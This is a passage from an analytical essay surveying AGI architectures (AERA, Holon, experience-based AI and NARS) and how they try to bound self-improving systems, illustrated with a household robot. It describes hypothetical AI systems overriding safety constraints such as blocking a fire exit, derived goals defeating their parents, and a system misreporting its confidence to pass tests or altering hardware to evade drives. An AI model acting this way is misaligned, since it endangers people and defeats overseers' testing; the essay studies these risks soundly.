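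The handle model does better and reaches 0.9. Then the door jams on a wet day. The failed prediction triggers another round of pattern extraction, which finds rain among the recent observations and produces the negative pre-condition about wet weather. From then on, the robot uses the handle model only on dry days. The system often narrows a useful model in this way before abandoning it. It can also broaden a model. In an example from the report, a system learning which buses go to Reykjavik University sees two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates arrive there. It replaces the licence plate with a variable, creating a more general rule that competes with the specific ones.

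Eventually the family replaces the back door with a sliding one, and pressing the handle no longer opens it in any weather. After thirteen failures in all, the model's reliability falls below 0.4, and after thirty-six it falls below 0.2 and the executive deletes the model. If the model had first succeeded 99 times, it would have taken 148 failures just to phase it out. Models with the longest records would be removed most slowly, even after the world had changed. Nivel and colleagues reduce this inertia by basing the decision on a reliability calculated from a fixed number of results instead of the full count.

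To save memory, the executive can also delete the least recently used models, which may include some that the system needs only in an emergency.

### How priorities decide what happens

AERA usually has more reasoning to do than it has time for. It divides the work into jobs, each of which applies one program to one piece of information, and repeatedly recalculates their priorities. It runs the most valuable jobs first and may never reach the others.

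The calculation starts with urgency:

urgency = 1 − (time left) / (longest time left for any input + U)

The positive constant U keeps the urgency of the input with the most distant deadline above zero. The executive multiplies urgency by likelihood to get an expected value. The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of all the models that led to it, so predictions lose value quickly as the chain of reasoning gets longer. A prediction that depends on five models, each with a reliability of 0.9, has a likelihood of 0.59. Goals get a similar score, but a goal loses value when the system predicts that the desired state will come about by other means.

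The priority of a forward job is the expected value of the input multiplied by the utility of the model. A model's utility is the highest expected value among the unmet goals it has produced, scaled against the highest such value for any model. A backward job uses the same formula with the model's predictions in place of its goals. The system therefore makes predictions mainly where they could serve a goal, and plans mainly around events it expects.

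The same scores determine whether the robot obeys a constraint. Before the robot acts on a subgoal, it simulates the result. Suppose it plans to put a chair by the front door for visitors, and the simulation predicts that the chair will block an exit. The goal of providing the chair then conflicts with the drive to keep exits clear, and the robot drops the plan only if that drive has the higher expected value.

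Suppose the most distant deadline in the system is 60 seconds away, U is 1 second, and both goals have a likelihood of 0.9. The visitors arrive in two seconds, which gives their goal an expected value of 0.87. If the exit drive has a deadline 30 seconds away, its expected value is only 0.46, and the robot blocks the exit. If the deadline is one second away, its expected value is 0.89, and the robot leaves the exit clear.

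In AERA, a constraint is a goal that competes with other goals. Nivel and colleagues wanted this flexibility so that a machine short of resources could postpone some of its main objectives. Postponement is reasonable when the goal is tidying a room, but dangerous when it is keeping a fire exit clear. A designer who wants an absolute limit would have to enforce it outside the system of goals, for example with a mechanical stop.

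The constraint also depends on what the system has learned. If no model connects boxes on the cellar hatch with a blocked exit, the simulation will show no conflict. AERA also simulates alternatives only while time allows, so a robot in a hurry will check fewer consequences, even though its drives have not changed.

### Changing methods and steady goals

Nivel and colleagues claim that AERA never repeats a known algorithm when it processes a given set of inputs. The robot has no stored procedure for letting in a visitor, so it assembles a plan each time from its current models, facts and priorities. A small change in one model's reliability, or a heavier workload, can lead to a different plan.

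Nivel and colleagues still expect the system to be reliable because it responds to feedback. A commuter who changes route with the traffic can still arrive at work on time every day because the destination stays the same. If pressing the handle fails, the robot's monitors detect the failure and the goal stays active, so other models can propose another way to open the door. Losing one model need not matter if several lead to the same result. This depends on the environment staying regular for long enough to learn from, as Nivel and colleagues acknowledge.

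This kind of reliability covers only results that the system has goals about. The robot may open the door every day, but use the handle on Monday and force the lock on Tuesday. If the owners care about the lock, they need a drive that covers it. An inspector who watches the robot open the door safely a hundred times also learns less than usual, because the robot may next use a method the inspector has never seen.

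### The S1 experiments

Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype called S1 on conversation, which combines words and gestures with precise timing. One person interviewed another by video link, each seeing the other as an animated figure across a desk with objects on it. Sensors tracked their heads and arms, a speech recogniser supplied their words and when each was spoken, and another program tracked pitch and silences. S1 received this data in real time until it could accurately predict the main types of event. It then replaced the interviewer in some sessions and the interviewee in others.

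In the first experiment, the interviewer told the interviewee to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them in new places. S1's seed contained:

- four commands: move hand, grab, release and point;
- models of what those commands do;
- categories such as colour, type of object and speaker's role;
- a few top-level goals, such as pleasing the interviewer, which the designers defined as getting a "thank you" or a new question.

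After watching about two and a half minutes of conversation, or 17 turns, S1 performed both roles without error. It had learned that it must grab an object before moving it. As interviewer, it could also get the other person to move an object by asking. S1 interpreted the word "it" as the object that received the most attention in its own scheduling.

In the second experiment the speakers discussed how to recycle objects such as a glass bottle, an aluminium can and a newspaper. The researchers limited the speech recogniser to 100 words, because it made too many mistakes without a limit, but they gave S1 no grammar and no list of sentences. Its seed rewarded an interviewer for getting the other person to speak and an interviewee for speaking. S1 observed for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns. The researchers reported that it then made no mistakes in either role, including in word order, gestures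 and timing.

The researchers watched recordings to look for errors and also used t-pattern analysis, a statistical method that finds sequences of events recurring with similar timing. In the second experiment, it found a pattern of 49 events that covered 77 per cent of the combined recordings and appeared both when two people talked and when S1 took either role. S1 took turns slightly more slowly than people usually do and had a somewhat smaller range of behaviour.

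This was impressive learning from a small seed. Language models now hold much freer conversations, but they train on vastly more text than S1 heard in 20 hours. The absence of errors is weaker evidence of long-term reliability. The second experiment's recordings of S1 lasted tens of minutes each, and at the pace of the observed interviews, half an hour holds about 200 turns. If the turns are independent, a system that fails on 1.5 per cent of them has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 200 without an error. A household robot working for ten years would need a far lower failure rate.

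The participants in the first experiment were two of S1's developers, and in the second, S1 talked with one of the people it had been watching. Nivel and colleagues argue that S1's skills should carry over to other people because the speakers were not actors and followed no script, but they did not test S1 with strangers.

One episode came close to testing a constraint. S1 had seen an interviewer interrupt when an interview was about to exceed its time limit. When S1 was the interviewer, the human deliberately gave long answers to the early questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted, so it had learned to respect a limit in a new situation. But S1 would have failed its goals by overrunning. To test whether the constraint would hold when S1 had a reason to break it, the researchers would have had to give S1 a drive that it could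 satisfy better by breaking the constraint, or let someone try to persuade it to do so.

AERA's facilities for modelling its own operation and adjusting its own settings were working, but S1 did not use them for this purpose in the experiments. Nobody therefore saw what happens when a system under pressure can lower the priority of its own drives. Nivel and colleagues also acknowledge that S1 learned only from surprises in what it observed, had trouble with hidden causes and had no curiosity to make it seek missing knowledge. They considered the work too recent to show that the approach would scale up.

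The results support one premise of the control argument, that a system can add and remove many small models and end up with a coherent skill. They provide almost no evidence about the bounds, because neither experiment tested them.

### AERA since 2013

Researchers at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines are still developing AERA, which they now also call the Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture. Cisco Systems has helped fund the work since 2019. The project describes AERA as the only implemented system that can achieve bounded recursive self-improvement.

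The researchers have since partly addressed the dependence on observation. According to OpenAERA's *Methodology*, the system learns causal models in real time by performing experiments. This should help it tell the handle from the kettle, since it can press the handle and see what happens. Experimenting also makes the constraints more important, because a robot that experiments with furniture may block an exit before it has learned what blocks one.

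The README for OpenAERA, the open-source version of AERA, has a table that lists the system's functions and marks those the developers have demonstrated. Many of the basic functions are marked, including predicting from models, simulating goals derived from drives, and retesting models that the system had phased out. The system also now keeps a record of deleted models so that it does not create them again.

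The gaps in the table matter more for control. The developers have not ticked most of the functions that handle "anti-goals", which are goals that something should not happen. The unticked functions include deriving an anti-goal from a drive and resolving a conflict between a prediction that something will happen and a prediction that it will not. Learning from the unexpected achievement of an ordinary goal, the step that produced the robot's handle model, is also unticked. A blank does not mean that a function fails, and the S1 experiments used earlier code. But a rule such as "never block an exit" depends on the anti-goal functions, and the table does not show that they work.

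The group's recent publications focus on understanding and explanation. The 2024 entries on Thórisson's own publication list include a theory of how autonomous systems generate meaning from causal models, and a paper on using analogies to apply causal knowledge to new situations. *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) combines planning with explanations the system produces itself, and won a best paper award at that year's AGI conference. The list has no later papers, and OpenAERA's *Publications* stops at 2023.

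Explanations could help people foresee problems. If the robot can explain that it is putting chairs by the door because visitors are coming, the family can object before the habit spreads. But the explanation will be only as complete as the models behind it. If those models don't include the fact that the cellar hatch is an exit, the robot will not mention exits when it explains why it put boxes there.

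AERA has also influenced other designs. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a component for Goertzel's Hyperon in which rules for rewriting a network can also rewrite one another, and compares this to the way AERA treats its own models as things to improve. It does not adopt AERA's way of representing and running rules, which it considers unnecessary for the general idea and sometimes awkward to combine with Hyperon's other tools. Designers who borrow AERA's self-improving models without its fixed executive will need another way to restrain the system.

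### Holon and work on command

AERA's bounds are meant to limit a system, but they do little to help people redirect it. Two of AERA's designers later co-wrote *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022), which addresses this problem by presenting general intelligence as the ability to do "work on command". A user can change the system's task at any time, and the system should respond at once, reusing what it has already learned.

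In one example, a factory machine is assembling a product when someone tells it to stop immediately. The person gives it the specification of a different product, some new tools, and a list of defects and kinds of waste to avoid. The machine should start on the new product without long retraining. Commands can therefore include constraints as well as goals.

Holon makes this possible by keeping its knowledge of causes separate from its current task. Its knowledge of screws, heat and conveyor belts is not tied to any one product. When a goal or constraint changes, the system combines the same knowledge with the new instructions and recalculates its plans. Steunebrink and colleagues call this treating AI as a tool, not an organism. Users' deadlines also guide what the system explores. A household robot built this way would accept the family's second rule as part of its normal operation, whereas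 an AERA robot might resist it.

Holon is also meant to provide stronger safety guarantees. It uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine, to reason about a whole plan from the properties of its parts. If each step keeps the machine out of a forbidden area of the factory floor, and combining the steps preserves that property, then the whole plan keeps it out too. This restores some of the proof that AERA gave up, but only for particular properties of a plan, not for the agent's whole future.

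The guarantee is strongest when the terms of the constraint keep the same meaning, as coordinates on a factory floor do. The meaning of a word like "exit" may change. Holon can add new dimensions to its description of the world and revise how it interprets its own learned language. It also lets users state goals in terms it has invented. A constraint that uses such a term could change its effect as the system learns, even if each plan provably satisfies it.

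Easy redirection also makes safety depend partly on who gives the orders. If a machine promptly accepts new constraints, a careless owner or an intruder may be able to remove old ones just as quickly. The family would need to decide who may change the exit rule, and the system would need a reliable way to recognise those people.

Steunebrink and colleagues report no experiments in this short paper, but they refer to a book that describes a reference implementation. They contrast Holon with deep-learning systems, which they say cannot handle a change of task after deployment without retraining. That contrast is weaker now, because agents built on language models routinely accept new instructions mid-task without any change to their parameters. Holon's more distinctive goal is to keep learning from its work and accept new orders while still showing that its plans respect their constraints.

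## Experience-based AI: testing changes instead of proving them

AERA changes itself without first proving that the changes are good. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) generalizes this practice to a proposed class of systems called experience-based AI, or EXPAI, with AERA as the working example. Such a system makes a change and then judges it by how it has performed in use, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that it is good.

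Bas Steunebrink led the project at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, lists a recommended grant of $196,650 for the project in *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)*. In return, IDSIA promised "a widely applicable EXPAI growth control methodology".

Earlier theorists had mostly asked whether an agent could prove a proposed change safe. Steunebrink and colleagues thought this skipped the harder questions of how a system comes up with changes worth considering and what happens to it during the years it spends trying them out.

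### Three objections to proofs

A proof shows that a system will do its job if certain assumptions hold. Steunebrink and colleagues argue that in a setting as complex as the real world, those assumptions will always be idealised, inaccurate and incomplete. For example, designers might prove that the household robot never blocks an exit by assuming that every exit is a door, but the robot could still block a window that someone needed to escape through. Steunebrink and colleagues prefer evidence that the system will keep trying to serve its purpose when its instructions are incomplete and its circumstances are hostile.

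Their second objection is Löb's theorem, which stops a proof-based system from fully trusting its successors, though they acknowledge that researchers are looking for ways round it. The third is that a machine has to find a good change before it can prove anything about it. Unless the designers supply very powerful axioms, which takes great foresight, the search requires too much computation to finish. They add in a footnote that human designers are not perfectly wise, so a system might perfect itself in pursuit of a utility function that was wrong from the start.

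Steunebrink and colleagues call proofs about real environments "worthless", but that is too strong for a proof about locked code. They allow that engineers might formally verify parts of an EXPAI system, and present their approach as a complement to proof. The objection about assumptions also applies to tests, since a hundred successful trials in daylight reveal little about how a robot will behave in a power cut. Automated provers have improved greatly since 2016, but faster search does not supply the missing axioms about the house.

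### Five rules for changes

Steunebrink and colleagues expect changes to be frequent and numerous. The system will have to make them while new information keeps arriving and people keep giving it work. They therefore want every change to follow five rules, which Steunebrink's slides for a safety workshop in January 2017 abbreviate to FATRR:

- Fine-grained: each change adds or removes a granule, a very small unit of knowledge like one of AERA's models. The robot can learn one fact about one chair, but it cannot replace its whole method of moving furniture in a single step.
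- Additive: a new granule goes in beside the existing ones and overwrites none of them.
- Tentative: a new granule starts with very low confidence, so it has little influence.
- Rated over time: the system compares the granule's predictions with events and adjusts its confidence.
- Revertible: the system can delete a granule that performs badly.

The slides call the outcome a backward-looking "proof" of self-improvement. This is a loose use of the word, because a granule's good record covers only what it has done so far.

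The rules apply to knowledge. People set the system's requirements (its drives and constraints) and must be able to revise them while it runs, since they will find mistakes. Steunebrink and colleagues point out that this only makes sense if the system cannot modify its motivational subsystem, the routines that turn requirements into subgoals. They go further here than the 2013 report on AERA, which let outsiders instruct the system only indirectly.

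They also require any system with constraints to have a drive to keep its knowledge of the world up to date. Without it, the robot could avoid registering a blocked exit by never looking at the exits. The system cannot delete this drive. But they concede in a footnote that even careful programming cannot rule out more sophisticated ways around a drive, such as a machine altering its own hardware, and they leave such cases to testing.

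### Why a new granule may only predict

Like AERA's models, a granule can both predict events and propose subgoals. EXPAI lets a new granule only make predictions until there is enough confidence in it, based on its record. A wrong prediction wastes a little computing time, whereas a wrong subgoal can lead the system to take a mistaken physical action.

The following example uses made-up numbers, because the paper gives none. One morning a chair happens to be standing beside the front door, and the frail resident sits down on it and puts on her shoes without help. As it did with the door handle, the robot creates two candidate explanations, one connecting the shoes with the chair and the other connecting them with the radio, which was playing at the time. The designers have chosen a more cautious version of AERA's reliability formula:

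confidence = correct predictions / (all predictions + 5)

A granule may propose subgoals once its confidence reaches 0.7. The system deletes any granule whose confidence is still below 0.25 after twelve predictions. The chair and radio granules both start at zero. The chair granule is right all twelve times, so its confidence is 12/17, or 0.71, and it may propose subgoals. The radio granule is right four times out of twelve, so its confidence is 0.24, and the system deletes it before the robot ever switches on a radio to get someone to put on her shoes.

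This is a sensible precaution, but it tests only how well a granule predicts, and the robot will use the granule to choose actions. Suppose the resident's daughter puts out the chair on mornings when she visits, and also loosens the laces. The chair granule will predict perfectly, yet the robot will achieve nothing by moving the chair. Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues (2016) themselves say in *About Understanding* that correlations are enough for some predictions, but achieving a goal takes knowledge of causes.

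Curiosity is meant to fill this gap. An EXPAI system sets itself goals to test its own hypotheses and pursues them when they do not conflict with its other goals. The robot could put out the chair on a morning when the daughter is away and see what happens. But the robot would then be acting on a granule that evidence did not yet support. Steunebrink and colleagues write that the system will delete unsupported granules "without ever having affected the external behavior of the system", but that can be true only of granules the system has not experimented with.

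### The argument for recursive self-improvement

Steunebrink and colleagues argue in eight steps that a system built this way will improve itself recursively, without searching for proofs:

1. The world has regularities that a learner can exploit, and it is "not too deceptive and adversarial", especially while a teacher and guardian protects the system in its early stages.
2. Granules hold all the system's knowledge and skills in very small pieces of one kind, and together they fully determine its behaviour.
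3. The system learns by three separate processes. It adds granules to explain unexpected successes and failures, deletes the worst performers, and compresses reliable granules into more general or faster ones.
4. The system is curious. It examines its granules' ratings and sets itself goals that would fill gaps in its knowledge, which it pursues unless they conflict with the goals people have given it.
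5. From steps 2 and 3, learning changes the whole of what determines the system's behaviour, and continues throughout its life.
6. From steps 1 and 4, the system keeps gathering good experience.
7. From steps 5 and 6, the system improves itself.
8. The system runs continuously and always applies its best current knowledge, both to the goals people gave it and to those that come from curiosity. It therefore uses each improvement to make better ones, which is recursive self-improvement.

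Only the first step makes a claim about the world outside the system. Engineers can make the next three true by building the system as described, and the rest are inferences. The assumption of regularities looks safe in a household, which has plenty of them. The assumption about deception is vaguer, since Steunebrink and colleagues do not say how much is too much. A lodger who wanted the back hall for storage could deliberately use the front door whenever the robot was watching. The robot would correctly record that nobody left by the back door, and the granule's rating would rise as fast as if the pattern were natural. A guardian might notice this in the first year but perhaps not in the eighth.

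This argument is also in some tension with the case against proofs. Steunebrink and colleagues wanted assurance that would hold in adversarial circumstances, but their argument begins by assuming that circumstances are not too adversarial.

The inferences are looser than the numbered steps make them look. Good experience leads to improvement only if the system keeps more helpful granules than harmful ones. The ratings make this likely for granules that predict well, but they do not measure any other kind of merit. The step to recursion depends on knowledge alone, because the controller, the procedure that chooses what to do next, never changes. A robot that knows more about doors can explain surprises involving doors better, and so learn more from each one. This fits the definition of recursive self-improvement, but the argument does not establish how fast the system will improve or whether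 the improvement will level off.

Steunebrink and colleagues do not treat the argument as evidence of safety. They say that proving in advance that a system can improve itself is not enough, and insist that people must manage its growth by teaching, testing and intervening.

### Sound knowledge and permitted acts

Experience-based AI divides the safety of a change into two kinds of integrity. A change has epistemological integrity if it does not break useful knowledge and skills the system already has. It has action integrity if the abilities it adds or alters do not lead to acts that violate people's constraints.

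Steunebrink and colleagues give three reasons why adding a granule without a prior proof is safe: granules are small, they start with low confidence, and they capture patterns the system has observed. These reasons suggest that a new granule will not disrupt what the robot already knows, but none is about constraints. So Steunebrink and colleagues say that their argument up to this point has dealt only with epistemological integrity, and that action integrity needs different measures.

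A small piece of knowledge can have large consequences. Suppose the chair beside the front door really does help the resident with her shoes, and the daughter has nothing to do with it. The granule is then true and useful, and it has a perfect record. Once it is allowed to propose subgoals, it proposes putting a chair there every morning, which narrows an exit. Neither the granule's size nor its rating prevents this.

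EXPAI's safeguard here is to simulate each subgoal before committing to it, as AERA does. The simulation will find a conflict only if another granule predicts one, for example by predicting that a person with a walking frame cannot get past the chair.

Even epistemological integrity is less secure than the three reasons imply. Adding a granule doesn't overwrite anything, but memory is finite, so enough additions will force the system to delete older granules. Compression is also risky because a rule that is reliable for the front door may be wrong when the system extends it to every door in the house.

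### Test Theory

Steunebrink and colleagues propose to address action integrity with Test Theory, a method by which people gradually build trust in a growing system. They imagine something like school, with lessons and play between the tests. Unlike schoolteachers, who can take a working human brain for granted, the people who raise an EXPAI system are still developing its brain and working out the requirements they want it to follow.

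A test has five parts: a task, defined by a set of requirements; the agent; pressure; a stakeholder, the person who judges the result; and consequences, which the stakeholder decides in advance for each result. A good result may lead to deployment, and a poor one to further lessons or to scrapping the system and starting again. A test may also reveal a mistake in the requirements, which the stakeholder then corrects.

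A test shows more about whether a system respects its constraints when the system is under pressure. The task should bring it close to breaking both a rule of the test and one of its long-term rules. For the household robot, the task might be to clear the dining room in twenty minutes without scratching the floor. The testers fill the cupboards beforehand, so that the only convenient place left for the chairs is in front of the back door. They then cut the time to ten minutes, and later to five. A robot that leaves some chairs in the dining room and reports that it could not finish has its priorities right. Steunebrink and colleagues advise starting where failure does little harm, and this test could start in an empty house.

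They also want to know how a system fails. Testers gradually increase some interference, such as noise or a shortage of memory, and plot performance against it. The robot degrades gracefully if it clears the room a little more slowly each time they dim the lights, and it is brittle if it works at full speed until it suddenly puts a chair in front of the door. Another robot may also stop suddenly, but only after warning that it can no longer tell where the exits are. It might look just as brittle from its performance alone, but Steunebrink and colleagues argue that it can earn trust by reporting how confident it is that it can keep meeting its requirements.

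Such reports are useful only if the confidence is accurate. Steunebrink and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified a few orange stripes as a baseball with very high confidence. They believe a system with real understanding would recognise interference and report low confidence. That seems right for interference the system knows about, such as dim light. But a robot that has never learned that the cellar hatch is an exit will report full confidence while it stacks boxes on it. A system with a reason to pass a test could also misreport its confidence, so Steunebrink and colleagues want testing to begin before a system can deceive.

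### What counts as understanding

Test Theory needs a definition of understanding, which *About Understanding* provides. A phenomenon consists of elements, which are related to each other and to things outside the phenomenon. A system understands the phenomenon to the degree that its models represent these elements and relations completely and accurately. A robot with good models of hinges, latches and handles understands how the parts of an exit work. If it has no model connecting exits with fires or with people who need to get out, it doesn't understand what the exit rule is for.

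Thórisson and colleagues propose four kinds of evidence that a system understands a phenomenon: predicting it, achieving goals with it, explaining it, and recreating it. They regard prediction as the crudest, because it may rest on correlation. A system can sometimes achieve goals by a trick, without a correct causal model. Recreation, perhaps the strongest evidence, means producing a model detailed enough to reproduce the phenomenon's essential features, as the robot might by planning escape routes for a house it has never seen. Testers should use all four, since leaving one out increases the risk of concluding that a system understands when it doesn't.

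Good results on all four would still not show that the robot will keep the exits clear, because it could understand the constraint and still violate it. Steunebrink argues in his slides that a machine cannot keep to ethical constraints unless it understands how chains of actions lead to violations. This makes understanding necessary but not sufficient, so the pressure tests have to show whether the robot actually keeps to the constraint.

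*Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017) describes how such tests could work for an electronic circuit. The circuit adds three binary digits, A, B and C, and its signals take time to pass through. In one kind of test, the AI system receives some of the signals and has to infer others. This tests deduction when the system infers effects from causes, and abduction when it infers likely causes from effects.

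In another test, all signals start at 0, and the system must turn the output X to 1 before time 10 without ever letting signal Q become 1. It controls signals A and B but can only watch C. X turns on only if exactly one of two intermediate signals is on, and C determines one of them. The system therefore has to plan backwards from the deadline, watch C, and use A and B to give the other intermediate signal the opposite value. The task may be impossible if an opponent controls C and its signal arrives too quickly.

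This is a clear example of a constraint that a system can break because of poor understanding. It is also much easier to assess than a rule about exits, because Q always means the same thing. Bieger and Thórisson describe the tests but report no results from any system. They conclude that evaluating how systems acquire understanding will need a more general set of tests.

### The tool that was to follow

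*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* ends with a plan to turn Test Theory into a tool that could measure and steer a system's growth. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, published the same year by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, sets out what such a tool would have to measure. They point out that most AI tests measure performance at a single moment, while the systems they care about keep changing. Testers also need to know how fast a system learns, what it retains, and whether learning one task helps or harms another.

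They write performance on a new task Y, after training on a task X, as

P(Y, A, K(X, A, K₀, t₀ : tₙ))

Here A is the system, K₀ is the knowledge it starts with, and K(...) is the knowledge it has after working on X from time t₀ to time tₙ. If A is a robot, X is clearing a dining room by day, and Y is clearing it during a power cut, the formula gives the robot's score in the power cut after practising only by day. Testers could measure robustness by making Y less and less like X and tracking how the score changes. This requires a measure of how different two tasks are, which Bieger and colleagues say depends on a "yet-to-be-invented task theory".

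If the robot's score suddenly drops to zero, it may have broken down, or it may have sensibly stopped and called for help. The score alone would not show which, so testers have to look at the robot's reasoning. Bieger and colleagues suggest that measuring a system's explanations may be the hardest problem in evaluation, and they acknowledge that most of their questions still lack good answers.

*FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) presents part of a testing tool, an early program for building tasks from reusable components such as objects, motors, sensors and goals. In the simplest task, a system drives a simulated car across a finish line as quickly as possible without running out of fuel. Requiring the car to end up between two points turns the race into a parking task, and designers can add friction or a second dimension. The program measures the time and energy a system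 uses. These measurements help compare related tasks, but a car race does not test whether a system will respect a long-term constraint when breaking it would help.

The work on values is harder to trace. *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) reports that Steunebrink and his colleagues had drawn up requirements for making an EXPAI agent learn ethical values and feel compelled to follow them. The requirements were unpublished at the time, though Steunebrink had tried out key aspects on audiences at two meetings. The publications listed in the profile are three conference papers from 2016 and the 2013 report on AERA.

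By 2017, testing had become part of a larger programme. In *The Pedagogical Pentagon*, Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink (2017) treat it as one of five subjects in a science of teaching machines, alongside learners, tasks, training and teaching. They say that a full theory is vastly beyond the scope of their paper. They also note that poor test results are hard to interpret, because the learner may lack the skill, have misunderstood the instructions, or not care about doing well.

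Belenchia's 2021 master's thesis, *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, which Thórisson co-supervised, found that few if any tests existed to check whether a learner understands causal relations. By 2022, Steunebrink and Nivel were working on a different design, Holon, which Steunebrink and colleagues presented that year. The researchers had produced definitions, sample tests and a prototype task builder, but had apparently never built the tool for measuring and steering growth.

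### Ten thousand small changes

EXPAI replaces one large decision about safety with thousands of small ones, and the risks of those decisions accumulate. The same problem made proofs attractive to alignment theorists. If each of 10,000 changes has an independent 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful change is about 63 per cent. To reduce that probability to 1 per cent, the risk of each change would have to be about one in a million.

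Experience cannot establish a rate that low for a single granule, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent trials without a failure. The chair granule was allowed to propose subgoals after twelve. At the same level of confidence, twelve successes in a row cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 22 per cent. Most failed predictions are harmless, so this figure is not an estimate of danger.

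Real changes are not independent either. Ten thousand granules form almost 50 million pairs, and two granules can be harmless separately but dangerous together. The chair beside the front door might leave just enough room to get out. Another granule, learned on wet days, might lead the robot to put the umbrella stand there too. The stand alone would also leave enough room, but the two together block the exit. Both granules keep their good ratings, because the resident still gets her shoes on and the umbrellas still drip in the right place. Rating each granule by its own predictions will not reveal the problem, but simulating the whole plan might, if the robot has the time and the relevant knowledge.

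The best reply Steunebrink and colleagues could make is that changes are reversible. On the figures above, we should expect about one change in 10,000 to be harmful, and the risk from each depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a house has a 1 in 300 chance of a fire each year (another invented number). If someone notices the blocked exit and the robot corrects its mistake within two days, the chance of a fire during that time is about 1 in 55,000. If the exit stays blocked for five years, the chance is about 1 in 60. A system that corrects itself quickly can therefore make many mistakes and still be fairly safe. A Gödel machine with a false axiom has no comparable way to detect its error.

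This reply works only if something triggers the reversal. In EXPAI, a granule loses its rating when its predictions fail, but the predictions about shoes and umbrellas do not fail. The robot or a person therefore has to notice the blocked exit separately, and Steunebrink and colleagues acknowledge that a system may not sense every violation of a constraint.

The reply fails altogether when the harm is irreversible. Deleting a granule restores the robot's earlier knowledge but cannot undo a death in a fire. Some actions, such as giving the resident the wrong medicine, can do permanent harm the first time, before the robot has any results to learn from. Designers could let the robot learn by trial where people can undo its mistakes and block other actions with a fixed barrier, such as a locked medicine cabinet, but only for the dangers they foresee.

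## NARS and the case for control through education

AERA and experience-based AI both rely on drives that the system cannot rewrite. Pei Wang expects less from such protection because he thinks an adaptive system soon forms many goals of its own, and its original goals will not always determine what it does. He argues for controlling the system through its experience, especially what people teach it early in its development. This view grew out of his work on NARS, the reasoning system he has been developing since the early 1990s.

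### Beliefs and goals as evidence

NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. If w is the total evidence about a statement and w⁺ is the part that supports it, then

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

where k is a constant, usually 1. Frequency shows which way the evidence points, and confidence shows how much of it there is. Suppose the household robot runs on NARS and has found the exits clear on all nine occasions when the front hall was empty. It believes that an empty hall means clear exits, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. After a single observation the frequency would also have been 1, but the confidence only 0.5. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief.

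A goal is an event that the system desires to bring about. Its desire-value is a pair of numbers, like a truth-value, that measures the evidence that the event would lead to the system's overall desired state. That state is only a stand-in for all the current goals together, and it lets NARS work out what to desire with the same reasoning it uses to work out what is true.

Hahm, Xu and Wang (2022), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, describe what happens to a new goal, whether a user supplied it or the system derived it. NARS merges the goal with the evidence it already has for and against the same event, then calculates

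expected desirability = confidence × (frequency − 0.5) + 0.5

NARS weighs the evidence for and against a goal and pursues it only if the result exceeds a threshold, which represents how cautious the system is. If the system can bring about the desired event directly, it does. Otherwise, it uses its beliefs to reason backwards to further goals that might bring the event about. In one example, a car has the goals of driving forward and not hitting pedestrians. When a pedestrian appears, the goal of not hitting pedestrians provides evidence for braking and against driving on, which together favour stopping.

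A derived goal in NARS becomes independent of the goal that produced it. It competes with all other goals for processing time according to its priority, which fades unless renewed, and NARS discards the lowest-priority items when it runs out of room. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang justifies this by arguing that remembering where every goal came from would take too many resources, and that a goal may still be useful after the goal that produced it is gone. He calls this "functional autonomy", the psychologist Gordon Allport's term for the same thing in people. Hahm and colleagues accept that after a very long life a NARS may no longer pursue the goals it started with. AERA's software, by contrast, keeps putting the drives back into memory.

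### A goal that defeats its parent

Wang uses the term "goal alienation" for cases where a derived goal becomes an end in itself and may even prevent its parent from being achieved. The household robot can get there without any fault in its reasoning. Suppose the family gives it the exit rule in two forms, as a goal to have clear exits and as an instruction to avoid blocked ones, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. The threshold for action is 0.7. Bowen Xu, a researcher at Temple University, proposes in *Anti-Goal Reasoning* that a derived goal's frequency should be the product of the frequencies of the belief and the goal behind it, and its confidence the product of all four numbers. With made-up evidence, the story goes like this:

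1. From the goal of clear exits and its belief about the hall, the robot derives the goal of an empty hall, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.81. The expected desirability is 0.91, so the robot starts clearing the hall.
2. Over the next year, two other goals (quick vacuuming and room for the resident's walking frame) lead to the same goal with the same strength. A confidence of 0.81 corresponds to 4.3 units of evidence. Three times that amount raises the confidence to 0.93, so the robot now has a stronger desire for an empty hall than for clear exits.
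3. Some parcels arrive. The robot has learned from nine earlier deliveries that stacking parcels on the cellar hatch empties the hall. This gives it 5.1 units of evidence for stacking them there again.
4. On one of those earlier occasions a plumber tried to climb out through the hatch and couldn't. That single observation, combined with the instruction to avoid blocked exits, gives 0.8 units of evidence against.
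5. The combined evidence has frequency 0.86 and confidence 0.85, for an expected desirability of 0.81. The robot covers the hatch.

If the robot had seen nine people get stuck, the expected desirability would have been 0.54 and the parcels would have stayed in the hall. A stronger exit rule would hardly have helped. Raising the rule's confidence from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the evidence against the plan only from 0.8 to 1.0 units, because the main limit is how little the robot knows about the hatch. This supports Wang's claim that experience can matter more than the original goals.

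He argues against the obvious remedy of letting the system derive only goals that it can prove consistent with the original ones. He says this would produce something like a conventional computer, which does only what its users literally ask. He adds that people owe art, music and games to goal alienation, since these probably began as means to other ends, and concludes that "to ban it means to ban intelligence all together".

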